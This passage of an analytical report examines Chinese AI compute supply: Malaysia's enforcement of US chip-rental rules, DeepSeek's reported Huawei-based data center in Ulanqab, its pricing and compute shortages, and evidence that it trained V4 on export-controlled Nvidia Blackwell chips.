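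Only part of Malaysia's data center demand is at stake. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the maximum electricity demand of the country's 117 approved data centers at about 23,500 megawatts. But only 55 of them were operating in November, according to a caption in Tan (2026), *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Much of the demand is therefore for data centers that haven't been built yet, and many of the operating ones run ordinary cloud services for social media and online shops. Industry sources expect operators with established customers and a wider range of services to suffer less.

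Nvidia's own limit may be less restrictive than the rule for many operators. Nvidia reportedly told operators in early November to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business, while BIS's threshold is a fixed amount. An operator with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's limit, but that would be almost 15 times the US limit.

### Malaysia's government

The Malaysian government chose to cooperate. On 12 November it was already considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). On 18 November, two days after BIS released the rule, Johari said operators should comply with it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

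The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule treats data center services for third parties, which are central to the rental business. Johari planned to notify all 117 projects once the United States had officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Exporters had to follow the rule in the meantime.

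On 19 November a Malaysian deputy minister told parliament that the government would review shipments of AI chips for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies, according to Alhadjri and Zain (2026), *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. Five days later the trade ministry had the country's investment authority advise every operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies that BIS had just blacklisted. The advice goes further than the Entity List, which restricts sending those companies American goods but doesn't forbid a Malaysian landlord from renting them space.

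The ministry also corrected the list. BIS had listed three of the companies under Malaysia, but one of them, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary and neither runs nor rents a data center in Malaysia. The error is small, but it shows that BIS doesn't always know where the companies it restricts operate.

Investment helps explain Malaysia's caution. In the first nine months of 2026, the country approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment, more than a third of all approved investment. Across all industries, American companies were the largest foreign investors, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with 38 billion from China. American cloud companies are also the ones that can keep bringing in chips without a country license.

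### Chinese tenants and Beijing

The blacklist may affect Alibaba sooner than the rule does. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. If YTL follows the government's advice, Alibaba could lose access to those chips without the 90 days that other tenants have.

Tencent's warning that the rule might slow its next models is probably more informative than its assurance about cloud revenue, because a listed company has reasons to play down bad news.

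As of early December, Beijing hadn't relaxed its own limits on H200 imports to make up for the loss. So a developer that loses a cluster in Malaysia can't simply order the same number of Nvidia chips for a data center at home, even chips that Washington would let it buy.

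## What is DeepSeek planning in Inner Mongolia?

DeepSeek is reportedly planning a data center of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. It wants to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there to run its models, and it aims to have part of the site working by late 2027 or early 2028. Nearly all of this comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the project, and it is unclear whether it has signed a contract for the chips.

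The 160,000 chips would use only a little over a quarter of the planned power, and Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them.

### How the plan became public

In early April 2026, DeepSeek advertised several senior jobs in Ulanqab paying up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch*. The new staff would manage a data center from the start of the project through construction to daily operation. The openings included a data center engineer and a delivery manager, and the work included maintaining AI server clusters, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*.

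Bloomberg reported the size of the project on 30 July. ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026), a Russian account of the report, says DeepSeek wanted its own campus and also planned to lease capacity from other companies. Oladimeji (2026) gives the same target for the first part of the site, the end of 2027 or early 2028. At the time of these reports, nobody outside the project knew which chips DeepSeek would use.

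Bloomberg then learned that DeepSeek was preparing a large Huawei order, and on 4 September it published the number and model of the chips. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026) relays this report in Ukrainian. One source told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had no current plans to train models on the 950DTs, although Huawei designed them for training too. TechNode adds that these chips would account for only part of the site's eventual capacity. The rest could therefore hold other chips, including some for training.

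News since September has mostly been about DeepSeek's funding. On 22 October, Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) still attributed the Ulanqab project to "earlier reports", and DeepSeek didn't comment.

### Plans, orders and construction

| Part of the project | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in Ulanqab | DeepSeek advertised jobs in April 2026 | The company's own advertisements |
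| Campus of about one gigawatt | Reportedly under construction; first part due by late 2027 or early 2028 | Anonymous sources |
| At least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | Planned; no contract made public | Anonymous sources |
| Leased capacity | Planned; amount and landlords unknown | Anonymous sources |
| Funding | Two rounds in 2026, about $23 billion in total | Company registry and press reports |

Bloomberg's sources described an order that Huawei would need time to fill, but a customer can tell a supplier how many chips it wants long before signing a contract. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, the details not disclosed included the order's value, the delivery schedule and whether a contract had been signed. The September report gave the number of chips but none of those details.

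It is also unclear how much DeepSeek has already built. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies that have built computing infrastructure in Ulanqab. This may refer to an earlier, smaller installation, since Bloomberg's sources didn't expect any of the new campus to open before the end of 2027. ServerNews also reports that US officials think DeepSeek has used Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. Any servers DeepSeek already has in the region can't have included many 950DTs in September, because Huawei was only due to launch that chip in the last quarter of 2026, according to CBINews' *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026).

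### Why Ulanqab?

Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, with planned investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin Global. Electricity there costs 0.3 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data center running nonstop uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its electricity would cost roughly 2.6 to 3.1 billion yuan ($400 million to $450 million) a year. The average temperature is 4.3°C, which makes cooling cheaper.

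Caixin Global estimates that Ulanqab's cheap power would save a site of this size 5 billion yuan a year. The true saving is probably smaller, because that estimate implies the site would otherwise pay about 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which is more than most industrial customers in China pay.

The project would be large even for Ulanqab. Data services in the city used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier. At full power, DeepSeek's campus alone would use slightly more than that in six months.

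Using the site for inference is a little unusual. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that Chinese companies are moving training west for cheap energy and inference east to be near users. But Ulanqab is only about 350 kilometers from Beijing, and a signal takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between them, a delay that a user who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice.

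Caixin Global reports that a modular data center, assembled from factory-made sections, can be ready in Ulanqab in 100 days, and that ordinary construction in China takes 6 to 12 months. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) suggest that the first group of buildings at another campus in the city took roughly a year each from land clearing to operation, and that a second group is on track for about two years. At any of these speeds, DeepSeek has time to finish some buildings by late 2027 if work is already under way. A shortage of chips is more likely than construction to cause a delay.

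### Who is paying for it?

DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising more than $7 billion at a valuation of over $50 billion. A second, larger round followed in October. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the amount, but press reports put it at about 105.5 billion yuan ($16 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Company records show that the new investors' holding company owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that stake is worth about 106 billion yuan, which is consistent with the reported size of the round.

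Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL were the largest investors, each contributing about 9.6% of the round. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, and an entity under the state-backed broker Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7%. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* also reports that powerful state-backed institutions invested. Global Times calls computing power the "central priority" of the round.

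DeepSeek has raised about $23 billion, which would cover the 160,000 chips but probably not the whole campus. It also has to pay for training and staff. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a one-gigawatt data center with the most advanced chips costs about $50 billion, though ServerNews notes that data centers in China are usually much cheaper. Epoch AI's estimates for two sites with Huawei chips work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt.

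DeepSeek's sales contribute very little to funding the campus. Its revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan ($70 million), according to The Information, and it made a loss. To finish the campus, it would probably need loans, more investors or a stock market listing, which it has begun to prepare for. Leasing would reduce the initial cost because the landlord could buy the chips and recover the money through rent. It would also let DeepSeek add capacity before its own buildings are ready.

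### DeepSeek's shortage of chips for inference

DeepSeek said publicly in April that it didn't have enough computing power to serve its best model. It had just released V4 in two versions, the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Other companies pay to use them through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the models and receive answers. DeepSeek charges by the token, a word or part of a word.

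At launch, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and V4-Flash cost $0.28, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek attributed the twelvefold difference to "constraints in high-end compute capacity", Digital Pakistan reports, citing Reuters. The shortage can't account for the whole gap, because V4-Pro also needs more computation per token. But EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* reports that DeepSeek separately warned that a lack of high-end hardware limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle.

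DeepSeek predicted that V4-Pro would become much cheaper in the second half of 2026, once Huawei was shipping its Ascend 950 "supernodes" in large numbers. A supernode is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to work almost like one machine.

DeepSeek's prices fell earlier than it had predicted, then rose again. In May, it made a temporary 75% discount permanent, without saying whether more Huawei chips had made this possible. Amazon, Microsoft and some Chinese cloud providers were raising prices at the time, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. DeepSeek raised its own prices in August. During working hours, output now costs more than it did before the discount, but new input still costs less, based on the prices in Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026).

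| V4-Pro, yuan per million tokens | Before the discount | With the discount | Peak hours since August | Other hours since August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input the system has stored from earlier requests | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| New input | 12 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Output | 24 | 6 | 27 | 13.5 |

The 1,100% price increase in Caixin Global's headline applies only to stored input at peak hours. The price of output rose by 350% at peak hours and 125% at other times. Output at peak hours still costs about $4 per million tokens, compared with the $25 to $30 that OpenAI and Anthropic were charging in April.

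Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, when most Chinese offices are open. DeepSeek (2026) presented the half-price rate at other times as a way for customers to schedule their work more flexibly. The discount suggests that its chips are busiest during the day, since a company with plenty of idle chips would have little reason to encourage customers to shift their work to the evening.

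The higher prices may have other causes too. The August version of V4-Pro was better at long tasks, and DeepSeek was looking for investors, who would want to see more revenue. Still, by August DeepSeek had not made the price cut it had linked to Huawei's supernodes. CBINews repeated the forecast in September without mentioning the increase.

CnTechPost presents a DeepSeek outage of nearly 12 hours in late March as another sign of strain on computing power. The outage is weaker evidence than the prices, because software faults also cause outages.

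The shortage could get worse as models grow, because larger models take up more memory and need more chips just to hold them. An industry analyst cited by Global Times expects most leading Chinese models to have 5 to 8 trillion parameters, or weights, next year, compared with more than 2 trillion for the models DeepSeek is thought to be training now.

### Why delivery could take more than a year

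Huawei can't make enough 950DTs, mainly because it lacks components such as high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked thin chips joined by thousands of tiny vertical connections. One bad layer can spoil a whole stack. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make most of the world's supply. The United States has restricted exports of the memory to China since December 2024, so Huawei has to rely on stockpiles and Chinese production. Prices also rose more than sixfold in the six months before May 2026, according to Yicai Global.

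Huawei can finish only as many AI chips as it has memory for. One of Bloomberg's sources expected memory shortages to limit 950DT output in 2026 to the "low hundreds of thousands", as Outlook Business puts it. If this means 200,000 to 300,000 chips, DeepSeek's order would take between half and four-fifths of the year's production.

Huawei has other customers to supply. After DeepSeek adapted V4 to the Ascend 950, Chinese cloud providers ordered hundreds of thousands of the chips, according to The Next Web. Some of these orders were probably for the 950PR, a related chip that Huawei began producing a few months before the 950DT. Huawei also wants to export small quantities. It may need many 950DTs for itself, because it is putting up a building in Inner Mongolia with room for 100,000 AI chips.

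Delivering the chips over a long period wouldn't necessarily delay the campus, since its first part isn't due to open for about a year. If the chips come in batches from early 2027, DeepSeek could use the first ones in leased data centers and later ones in its own buildings. But DeepSeek wants more of Huawei's best chips than Huawei can make.

DeepSeek is also developing its own inference chip, though Reuters reported in July that the work was at an early stage. The Next Web suggests that the Huawei order might only be a stopgap until that chip is ready, and names SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, as DeepSeek's partner. DeepSeek's chip would probably run into the same shortages, because SMIC also makes Huawei's AI processors and an inference chip for large models needs a lot of fast memory.

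### Would it be among the largest Huawei clusters?

Bloomberg reported that the 160,000 chips would form the largest publicly known cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. Outlook Business and TechNode say more cautiously that it would be "one of" or "among" the largest. The cautious version is easier to defend because Epoch AI's estimates suggest that two sites in Inner Mongolia already have at least as much computing power.

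One is the Ulanqab campus of VNET, a Chinese data center company. The other is Huawei's own Horinger site, near the regional capital, Hohhot. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that the building for 100,000 chips will receive 950DTs and be about 76% full. Those 76,000 chips would add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would amount to about 78,000 H100-equivalents and 280 megawatts.

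| Site | Estimated computing power in late 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Projection (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 123,000 (221 megawatts) | 388,000 (700 megawatts) in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 (170 megawatts) | 141,000 (351 megawatts) in early 2028 |
| DeepSeek's 160,000 chips | None | About 78,000 (280 megawatts), date uncertain |

By this measure, DeepSeek's cluster would be about as powerful as Horinger is today and less than two-thirds as powerful as VNET's campus. By the time DeepSeek's cluster opened, VNET's campus could be five times as powerful.

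The comparison with VNET is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates computing power from satellite images, mainly of cooling equipment, and has to infer which chips are inside. It thinks VNET's campus has Huawei's older 910C chips, and it calls ByteDance's role as the user speculative. If VNET's buildings contain other chips or are half empty, DeepSeek's cluster could still be bigger. The chips at Horinger are less uncertain because Huawei owns the site.

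Horinger's AI chips are in several buildings in two separate zones, and they may not all be able to work on one job. DeepSeek could connect its chips more closely. Huawei's largest 950 supernode holds up to 8,192 chips, so 160,000 chips would fill about 20 of them. Whether all the chips can work together matters less for inference than it would for training. H100-equivalents also leave out memory, which inference depends on heavily.

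Other Chinese developers are building on a similar scale. The food delivery company Meituan said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Z.AI, formerly called Zhipu, is working on a one-gigawatt site that would use only Chinese chips. A person familiar with Huawei's production told Bloomberg that China could have several clusters as big as DeepSeek's by the time that one opens.

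The biggest rented cluster is probably much more powerful than any of these. ByteDance is believed to rent the Nvidia chips at Oracle's site in Malaysia. If the rough forecast for that site is right, those chips have about eight times the combined arithmetic speed of DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips.

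## Why has DeepSeek kept training its models on Nvidia chips?

DeepSeek has kept training on Nvidia chips mainly because it couldn't complete a long training run on Huawei's. According to press reports, it tried in 2025 with a model called R2 and failed, even with Huawei engineers in its office. Software and reliability seem to have been bigger problems than speed. DeepSeek has since rewritten much of its software for Huawei's chips, and it reportedly plans to train its next large model, V5, on them.

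DeepSeek probably trained V4, released in April 2026, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China. It is unclear where those chips were.

| Model | Training chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | DeepSeek's own technical report |
| R2 (planned for 2025) | Huawei Ascend chips, without success, then Nvidia chips | Anonymous sources |
| V4 (April 2026) | Nvidia Blackwell chips, number undisclosed | Outside analysis of the published weights |
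| V5 (training planned for 2027) | Huawei Ascend 950s | Anonymous sources |

### What training asks of a cluster

DeepSeek has run inference on independent groups of 32 Nvidia H800s, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). If a chip in one group breaks, the other groups keep serving users.

To train V3, by contrast, all 2,048 H800s had to work on one job. In each step, every chip processes a share of the text and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That takes at least about 350,000 steps.

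One broken chip can stop an entire training run. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 2,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips would stop about once a day. A Blackwell does as much arithmetic as roughly five of Huawei's 950DTs. A Huawei cluster of equal speed would therefore need about five times as many chips and would stop about every five hours, even if each chip were just as reliable.

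Faults that don't stop a training run can be worse than those that do, because a chip that occasionally miscalculates may spoil days of work before anyone notices. Training can also go wrong when the chips work properly. While DeepSeek was training V4, the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) sometimes jumped. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values inside the model. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while, so it had to change its training method to stop them. On an unfamiliar chip, engineers would first have to find out whether the model, the software or the hardware had caused the problem.

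#### Are Huawei's links too slow?

The links between chips matter a lot for V4 because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of V4-Pro contains 384 small networks, or experts, and sends each token to only six of them, plus one that handles every token. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many chips, so tokens constantly move between chips.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a rule for how fast the links have to be. A chip can hide the travel time by calculating with one group of experts while it sends data for another. For V4-Pro, this works if

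(operations per second) ÷ (bytes per second over the links) ≤ 6,144.

Each gigabyte per second of link bandwidth is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second. Huawei advertises about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the 950DT. That would need links of about 160 gigabytes per second, and Huawei advertises 2,000 gigabytes per second.

On paper, the links inside a Huawei supernode are more than fast enough. But the rule covers only the traffic between experts, and a cluster of several supernodes also relies on slower connections between them. The chips DeepSeek tried in 2025 were an older generation with slower links.

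### CUDA and CANN

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, software that Nvidia released in 2007. Huawei's counterpart, CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), is about a decade younger. Both include libraries of kernels, which are small programs that do one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, very quickly on a particular chip. Both also have a library for exchanging data between chips.

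Most AI developers don't write code directly for Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN. They use PyTorch, a free programming framework that calls the right kernels for them. PyTorch was designed mainly around CUDA, but Huawei maintains an adapter that makes it work with CANN. An ordinary model may therefore need few changes to run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

DeepSeek's models are unusual enough to need software written specially for them. V4's design would break down into hundreds of small operations without custom kernels, so DeepSeek wrote its own for most of them. It also replaced Nvidia's standard library for multiplying grids of numbers, because that library doesn't always give exactly the same result for the same token. DeepSeek wanted results identical to the last bit, partly to make hardware and software faults easier to find. It checks new kernels against handwritten CUDA ones. To move training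 to Huawei's chips, DeepSeek has to write and test equivalents of all this on a platform where it may be the first to run into many of the bugs.

CUDA's age also helps make it more reliable. Thousands of companies have trained models with it and reported problems, some on clusters larger than any DeepSeek is known to have used. Far fewer have trained models with CANN, and Huawei itself did much of the largest-scale training.

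The older Ascend 910C also has no hardware for arithmetic with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which DeepSeek uses in training. FP8 numbers take up half as much memory as 16-bit ones and move between chips twice as fast. The Ascend 950 generation does have FP8 hardware.

The software gap has narrowed in 2026. When DeepSeek published the V4 report, it had tested its method for hiding the time data takes to travel between chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, but it released only the CUDA version. On 30 September, it released Ascend versions of the main tools it had published for Nvidia chips, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press. They include a compiler and libraries for calculation and for communication between chips. Huawei helped by giving access to the chips' low-level instructions.

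In December, DeepSeek also released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) quotes an analyst who said that adapting Ascend to software built around CUDA had long been difficult and slow to pay off. Other developers can now reuse DeepSeek's work. But DeepInfer is for inference, and Cailian Press still considers the cost of moving training software the main limit on how many Chinese chips developers will buy.

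### The failed attempt with R2

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after the success of its R1 model that January. DeepSeek tried to train R2, which it had planned to release in May, on Huawei's Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the two companies still couldn't complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on inference.

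People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower links and weaker software. The report doesn't establish which of these problems stopped R2. The newspaper also reported that data labeling took longer than expected, which it described as another cause of the delay.

Bloomberg's September 2026 report, as relayed by Сизов, also says that DeepSeek tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips but had relied on Nvidia's. Neither outlet named its sources, and DeepSeek hasn't given its own account.

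Inference went much better. According to a book on Huawei's chips cited by Cailian Press, the two companies installed and tested more than 3,000 Ascend chips for V3 and R1 in about three days during the 2025 Chinese New Year holiday. The book is favorable to Huawei and may leave out difficulties, but the models did run on Huawei's cloud that winter.

### Post-training V4-Pro on the 910C

In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a team had trained V4-Pro on Huawei's older 910C chips. The team did only post-training, which adjusts a finished model so that it follows instructions and handles particular tasks better. DeepSeek had already done the pre-training, the much longer stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. The announcement therefore does not prove that the problems with R2 had been solved.

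The team used a cluster of at least 1,000 chips, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). Huawei took part, but the announcement lists the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute first, then a university campus and a data research institute. DeepSeek isn't among the partners.

The work was still harder than inference. The team updated all 1.6 trillion weights, which requires far more memory and communication between chips than answering users does. Less demanding methods change only a small fraction of the weights. The chips achieved more than 30% of their theoretical speed, according to 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026). That is respectable, since estimates for Nvidia clusters often use about 35%.

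Pre-training V4-Pro on the same cluster would have taken far too long. A common rule is that training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses on that token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, so its pre-training took about

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

A 910C can do about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30% of that speed, 1,000 of them would need about 16 months. A team could use more chips, but it would then have to keep many thousands of them synchronized for months, which this project didn't test.

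Jinrongjie (金融界) concludes that Chinese chips can now handle training top models, but Cailian Press points out that the project did not involve pre-training.

### Models trained from scratch on Chinese chips

Pre-training on Chinese chips is possible despite R2's failure, since other developers have completed it. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights and a design similar to DeepSeek's, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. But Huawei makes the chips and writes CANN, so its engineers could fix problems themselves, while an outside company would have to report them and wait for a fix.

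In January 2026 Zhipu (now Z.AI) released an image generator that it had trained entirely on Ascend chips, but the model is only about a hundredth the size of V4-Pro. Zhipu's main language models still seem to have been trained on Nvidia hardware, according to *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis by Unemployment Labs.

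Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is better evidence, because Meituan doesn't make chips. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and Huawei uses "superpod" for its supernodes, but Meituan doesn't name its supplier. Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia chips in the weights. LongCat-2.0 is presumably the model that Meituan said in June it had trained on 50,000 Chinese chips. If so, a company outside Huawei has done what DeepSeek couldn't in 2025, though possibly with newer chips.

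### Which chips trained V4?

DeepSeek's description of V4's training gives batch sizes and learning rates in detail, but not the chip type or cluster size. The V3 report included both.

Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, searched DeepSeek's published weights for evidence of which chips it had trained on. Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. Software generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of the original numbers. DePue tried trillions of combinations of seed and arrangement to find ones that matched the finished weights.

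V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800s that DeepSeek had disclosed using. V4-Flash matched the Blackwell B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched the Blackwell GB200 or GB300, which have 152. DePue expected the best accidental match to be about 8 standard deviations above chance, but the strongest match for each of the six Chinese models he linked to Blackwell was at least 49 above. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

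This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4's starting weights on Blackwell chips. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the training used them, because a developer could start a model on one chip and continue on another. But developers have little reason to do that with a model this size, and the simplest explanation is that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells. Specially configured AMD hardware could leave the same trace in V4-Pro, though DePue considers this very unlikely, and he ruled it out for V4-Flash.

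He estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 chips. V4-Flash needed perhaps 1,000 to 1,500. Both estimates are far below ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips in Malaysia, so DeepSeek could have kept training on Nvidia chips with a modest supply.

### Where are DeepSeek's Nvidia chips?

High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded before DeepSeek, bought about 10,000 A100s before the United States barred their sale to China in October 2022. DeepSeek then got H800s while Nvidia could still sell them in China. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including H20s and about 10,000 H100s. The H20s would have been legal to buy at the time, but the H100s would not have been if they were in China. DeepSeek has never confirmed having H100s.

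None of this explains how DeepSeek got the Blackwell chips it used for V4. Those chips came out after the restrictions, and nobody has reported a US license to send them to China, so DeepSeek must have used them abroad or obtained them in some other way.

#### Rented abroad?

Renting chips abroad would have been legal before November 2026, but no contract between DeepSeek and a foreign operator is public. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was trying to get remote access to American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The official also accused it of using shell companies there to evade export controls and of having large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia made that statement well before V4 and did not mention Blackwells in it.

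Renting a cluster of the right size would not have been unusual. The size of INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia falls within DePue's best estimate for V4-Pro. Nothing connects DeepSeek to that cluster, but other operators could have offered something similar. Сизов (2026) also notes in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* that the chips may have been in an offshore data center. A new rental of 2,000 Blackwells would be about six times the threshold in the November rule.

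#### Smuggled into China?

The main allegation of smuggling comes from The Information, which reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was building its new model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", while DeepSeek didn't respond. US officials have said they believe DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, but they haven't published technical evidence.

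DePue's findings are consistent with the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, and they make the officials' suspicions harder to dismiss entirely. But they can't show where the chips were, because a B200 leaves the same trace whether it runs in Malaysia or Inner Mongolia.

The two V4 models also matched different kinds of Blackwell hardware. B200s usually come in eight-chip servers, which are easier to take apart and move than the GB200's large racks. DeepSeek may therefore have used at least two clusters, possibly one abroad and one in China.

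### Will DeepSeek train V5 on Huawei chips?

Two reports from September 2026 seem to disagree about DeepSeek's plans. One of Bloomberg's sources said the company had no current plan to train on the 950DTs it wanted for Inner Mongolia. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told investors training on more domestic chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

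Both reports could be right. Bloomberg's source was talking about a single large order, and DeepSeek could use a separate, smaller batch of chips to prepare for training. Liang gave a goal and a delivery date but no plan for a particular model. Liang and the source are less likely to have meant different chips, because the 950DT was the only training chip Huawei had scheduled for the fourth quarter. Liang was also raising money, partly from state-backed investors who would have liked to hear about domestic chips.

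Later reports are closer to Liang's version. In October, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) said that DeepSeek was reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future AI chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported on 3 November, citing several industry sources, that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Ascend chips. Cailian Press specifies pre-training. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the model's core hardware.

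These November articles probably rely on the same reporting, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. If they are correct, DeepSeek either changed its plans after early September or had plans that Bloomberg's source didn't know about.

DeepSeek wouldn't need all of its planned 160,000 chips for training. It would take 10,000 to 13,000 950DTs to match the arithmetic speed of the 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells in DePue's estimate for V4-Pro. DeepSeek would need more for a larger V5, or if the cluster lost a lot of time to failures. Huawei could probably supply that many in 2027 even with its memory shortage, though any chips DeepSeek uses for training are unavailable to serve customers.

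As of early December, public evidence that DeepSeek uses Ascend chips at scale is still limited to inference. DeepInfer already handles large amounts of user traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips* (2026).

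## How does renting Nvidia chips compare with buying Huawei's?

A Chinese company gets much more arithmetic for its money by renting Nvidia chips abroad than by buying Huawei's, so renting is the better deal for training. For generating answers, which depends more on memory speed, the two cost about the same. Huawei's chips carry less legal risk, but buying them takes far more money up front, and Huawei can't make enough of them. Some of the biggest Chinese companies use both.

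The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek reportedly wants for Inner Mongolia can do as much arithmetic as about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s and read from memory as fast as 80,000.

### The chips on paper

Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, gave the main figures for the 950DT in a 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a year before the chip was due. The chip does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or one petaflop at FP8. It has 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which it can read at 4 terabytes per second.

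| Chip | Available from | FP8 performance (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips, both directions |
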